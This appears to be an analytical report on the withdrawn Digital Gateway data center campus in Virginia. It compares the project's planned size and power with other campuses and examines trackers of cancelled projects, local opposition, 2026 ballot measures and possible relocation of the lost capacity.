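The billing could only refer to plans, because nobody had built any part of the campus. The table compares it with three other American campuses, using figures that their developers announced in 2024 and 2025:

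| Campus | Planned floor area | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | 22.2 million sq ft | 1.7 to 6 gigawatts (estimates) |
| Fermi America, Amarillo, Texas | 18 million sq ft | 11 gigawatts |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | About 4 million sq ft at first | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Stargate (OpenAI and Oracle), Abilene, Texas | About 4 million sq ft | 1.2 gigawatts |

The claim was fair by floor area when the Board voted in December 2023. China Telecom's information park in Inner Mongolia, which often tops lists of the largest sites in operation, has about 10.7 million square feet, less than half of what the Board approved. The Digital Gateway was also larger than the Amarillo plan. But Dulles South, across Sudley Road, would have had 43 million square feet. By July 2026, the Digital Gateway was therefore not the largest campus proposed in Prince William County, though it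 may have been the largest that any government had approved.

The Digital Gateway's claim to be the largest campus by power was out of date well before QTS withdrew. Meta was already building Hyperion, whose 5 gigawatts exceeds all but the highest estimates for the Digital Gateway. Fermi America's 11 gigawatts exceeds every estimate, although a company can announce such a number long before it has the power plants or the tenants. The Digital Gateway was never the largest by capacity in operation, since it had none, while the first buildings at Abilene were running in 2025.

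Power is a better measure than floor area of how much AI capacity the country gave up, because a developer can now fit a very large amount of computing into a campus a fifth of the Digital Gateway's size. The Abilene plan works out to about 300 watts per square foot, compared with 135 for the Digital Gateway at 3 gigawatts. At Abilene's density, the Digital Gateway's approved floor area would have needed about 6.7 gigawatts.

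### How much capacity the country lost

No capacity under construction was lost, because neither company had ever been free to clear land. In the first half of 2026, builders had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*. Tenants had already leased 80.4 percent of it.

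A finished Digital Gateway using 3 gigawatts would have added about as much supply as these markets now add in 13 months. Their supply grew by a third in one year, or about 2,750 megawatts, to 10,903 megawatts. The campus would have equaled 40 percent of the construction CBRE counted, but that share overstates its importance because the companies expected to take two decades to build it, while most of the projects in CBRE's count should open within a few years.

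Long-range forecasts allow a comparison with planned capacity. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites a BloombergNEF forecast that American data centers will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) puts the requirement at 167 gigawatts by 2030. The shares are:

| Estimated demand of the Digital Gateway | Share of 106 gigawatts | Share of 167 gigawatts |
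|---|---|---|
| 1.7 gigawatts | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 gigawatts | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 gigawatts | 5.7% | 3.6% |

These shares are still too high for the years the forecasts cover. If construction had started in 2027 and continued at an even pace for 20 years, about 40 percent of the campus would have been running by 2035. That is 1.2 of the planned 3 gigawatts, or roughly 1 percent of BloombergNEF's total. The firmest part of the plan was the two substations, out of 14, that Dominion had tried to move ahead with. At an average size, they would have supplied about 430 megawatts.

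The forecasts are uncertain. The total for the earlier year is larger, and the two differ by 61 gigawatts, many times the size of the Digital Gateway. Such totals vary partly because developers often ask for power in several places before choosing one. A share of "planned capacity" therefore includes many data centers that nobody would have built anyway.

### Who counts the stopped projects, and how

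Much of the press relies on Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company that sells the detailed versions of its reports. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers cases up to March 2025. It classifies a project as "blocked" when authorities deny it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as "delayed" when opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. The Digital Gateway was the largest project on the list, at $24.7 billion, and made up more than half of the $46 billion in the delayed group.

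The blocked projects totaled $18 billion, and $14 billion of that was a single project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the first one stayed in the blocked total. Data Center Watch also listed as blocked a $500 million data center near Richmond that the developer DC Blox had already revived on the same site, at a third of the size. Under its own definition, a revived project should count as delayed. Without these two projects, the blocked total falls to about $3.3 billion.

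Later counts are much higher. Two other trackers, Relae and Heatmap Pro (the data service of the news site Heatmap), cover only projects that developers or governments ended. Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The table also draws on Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

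| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Investment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion | 3.5 gigawatts |
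| Heatmap Pro | 2026, to early October | Canceled | | Over $260 billion | |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | |

In the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch counted almost four times as many projects as Heatmap Pro. Delayed projects probably account for most of the difference, so it would be wrong to treat the $130 billion as investment the country lost. Adding up the quarterly totals could also count projects more than once if they stay in dispute.

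The dollar figures are weaker evidence than the project counts. One very large project can dominate a total, as the Digital Gateway and Tract's Arizona campus did in the first report. In early 2026, the proposed $13.5 billion Sentinel Grove Technology Park in Florida made up almost a third of Heatmap Pro's total. Trackers may also value projects differently. Data Center Watch valued the Digital Gateway at $24.7 billion, while Broadband Breakfast reported that its developers spoke of $40 billion to $50 billion. Including one full set of computers would raise the project's value to about $74 billion, more than Relae's estimate for all 16 projects stopped in the third quarter.

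*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion. Relae's $64 billion for one quarter is unrelated to the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first report.

Still, the trackers show that cancellations have risen quickly. Heatmap Pro found six in 2024, 25 in 2025, and 20 in the first three months of 2026. Relae's third-quarter count rose from seven to 16 in a year. Some of this growth comes from companies proposing more data centers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in one year. The canceled projects that Heatmap Pro counted from January 2025 to March 2026 would have used 8.2 gigawatts, several times what the Digital Gateway could have added by 2035.

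Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Developers planned to complete 140 data centers with 16 gigawatts of demand in 2026, according to the research firm Sightline Climate. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that 30 to 50 percent of them would be late. The firm blamed power constraints and grid equipment shortages as well as community opposition. It was tracking only nine canceled projects at the time, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data Center Watch itself warns that attributing delays to opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

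### How typical the Digital Gateway was

The Digital Gateway ended in an unusual way. Of the 16 projects in Relae's third-quarter count, local governments stopped seven with formal denials and four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. QTS also withdrew, but after two years of lawsuits over a project that the local government had approved. Most successful opponents win earlier, before a board grants an approval that a court would have to void.

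The politics behind it were much less unusual. Ann Wheeler's defeat in Prince William fits a pattern of political backlash against data centers. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, a town in neighboring Fauquier County, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a $100 million project in June 2023, and the new board canceled it the next month. King George County, southeast of Prince William, approved a $6 billion Amazon campus in December 2023, the same month as the Digital Gateway rezonings. A newly elected board then voted to renegotiate the agreement and considered returning more than 500 acres to agricultural zoning.

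Digital Gateway also wasn't the only data center campus proposed near a Virginia battlefield. Culpeper County's planning commission unanimously turned down a $12 billion campus at Brandy Station in June 2024, partly because of its effect on Culpeper Battlefields State Park. The county's supervisors had not made a final decision by March 2025. In Fauquier County, the developer of a $400 million project withdrew before its planning hearing, although opponents there objected mainly to noise, water, power and the loss of countryside.

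Other Virginia projects survived local opposition. Fairfax County's planning commission indefinitely deferred Plaza 500, a $165 million data center near homes, in November 2022. Its developer, Starwood Capital, applied again in February 2024 and won initial approval from the county's supervisors that September. Opponents then turned to the substation and power lines it needed. Powhatan County, west of Richmond, approved a 300-megawatt campus by three votes to two. Local opposition in Virginia often delays a project by a year or two and sometimes stops it.

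Sentinel Grove is a better test of whether a developer can avoid a fight through careful design. Its backers promised that the project would supply its own water and that the 60-foot buildings would be set far enough back that drivers would not see them. The planning board still refused to support the 1-gigawatt project in October 2025. The developers withdrew in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI, so state politics may have mattered as much as the neighbors' opposition.

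### Moratoria and the November 2026 votes

Governments have also begun to act before a developer applies, sometimes with a moratorium, a temporary halt that gives officials time to write rules. Twelve days after QTS withdrew, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local and state restrictions that were imposed before any specific project. An early restriction would have spared the Oak Valley plaintiffs years in court, but most moratoria expire, so they may only delay a developer who is willing to wait.

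Voters have gone further. By 13 November 2026, Americans had decided 47 ballot measures on data centers that year, and 46 of the results favored limits, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the 40 that went against data centers:

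- Voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. The partial bans include some that apply only to large data centers.
- They approved seven other measures, including a requirement in Grove City, Ohio, that voters approve developments above certain limits on land, electricity or water.
- They defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, from residential to industrial use.

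The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews for large developments by 325 to 105. The city had already approved a multibillion-dollar data center that the measure would not have affected. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

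Winning 40 of 41 contests is strong evidence of how people vote when the question reaches the ballot, but it does not measure opinion everywhere, because these votes mostly take place where a project or a campaign has already stirred people up. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force. None of the contests was in Virginia, where opponents have had to work through elected boards and the courts.

### Developers who fight back

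Developers have started to resist local limits, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* describes them as "already finding victory". One of the clearest cases is in Saline Township, Michigan, where the township board refused to rezone land for a data center in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks, and construction of the $16 billion project went ahead. The elected board cast the vote against rezoning, although Fortune calls it a vote by residents.

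Michigan law generally bars localities from completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. In states with a rule like this, a full ban is easier to challenge in court than a size limit or a refusal to rezone one site. A small township may also settle because it can't afford a long case. Prince William County could afford to litigate, and did so on the companies' side.

The Saline case weakens the claim that residents can stop any project, but it does little to help a company in QTS's position. Prince William had 55 data centers and a district set aside for more, so it had not excluded them. QTS would have had to show that the county acted unlawfully in keeping them off Pageland Lane in particular, which is a much harder argument to make.

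### Where the investment is going

QTS's $5 billion in central Virginia is weak evidence of relocation because Bafna's report does not describe it as new spending or as a replacement for the Digital Gateway.

The campus that QTS announced in Hall County, Texas, 11 days after withdrawing is a better candidate for replacing the lost capacity. Its cost, more than $10 billion, is also close to QTS's share of the nearly $25 billion that Prince William's staff expected at Pageland Lane. But the two figures may cover different things, and QTS might have built the Texas campus even if the Virginia one had gone ahead. The Texas campus replaces lost capacity only if QTS made it bigger, or started it sooner, because the Virginia project failed.

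In All Virginia News, John Dinsdale described investment moving toward Texas and the Midwest, but he was referring to the whole industry rather than QTS. Texas has been fairly welcoming. In September 2024, for example, Fort Worth's city council approved zoning for a $750 million campus against its zoning commission's advice. The Midwest now looks riskier for developers. Voters passed 17 full and partial bans in November 2026, including 11 in Ohio and three in Kansas. Companies that leave Virginia to escape opposition may meet it again, and each move delays them.

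How far the work can move also depends on the type of computing. A company can train an AI model far from its users, wherever land and electricity are cheap. Many cloud services need to be close to customers and to other data centers, which is one reason Northern Virginia became so large. The Digital Gateway had no announced tenants, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of its work could have moved to Texas. Some of it may not have to go far, since Prince William County counted 17 data centers under construction in 2025.

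### Telling delay, relocation and loss apart

Counts of stopped projects can't show what happened to the computing that the projects would have housed. That takes different evidence:

| Outcome | Evidence that would show it | The Digital Gateway so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A new application for the same land | No application reported by late November 2026 |
| Relocation | Intended tenants taking space elsewhere that they would not otherwise have taken | A QTS campus in Texas, with no known link to tenants for Pageland Lane |
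| Real loss | AI companies running fewer chips in a given year than they had planned, because they had nowhere to put them | No published evidence |

Most of this information is in leases, power contracts and chip orders, which companies rarely publish. But an outside researcher could list every project that opponents stopped in 2025 and check a few years later whether each developer had opened a similar number of megawatts, and if so, where and how late. Data Center Watch's notes on Tract and DC Blox show that such tracing is possible. The researcher would need to measure power instead of dollars and allow for projects that would have failed anyway for lack of electricity or customers.

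If sites with electricity are the main shortage, losing one reduces a company's computing until it finds another, whereas a company limited mainly by chips can still run every chip it can buy. Sites appear to be the main shortage, since CBRE reported that vacancy in the main markets fell to 1.4 percent even as supply grew by a third. But Pageland Lane did not have electricity ready for use. Stopping a campus a tenth of its size, with power reserved and tenants signed, would probably reduce AI companies' computing more over the next few years.
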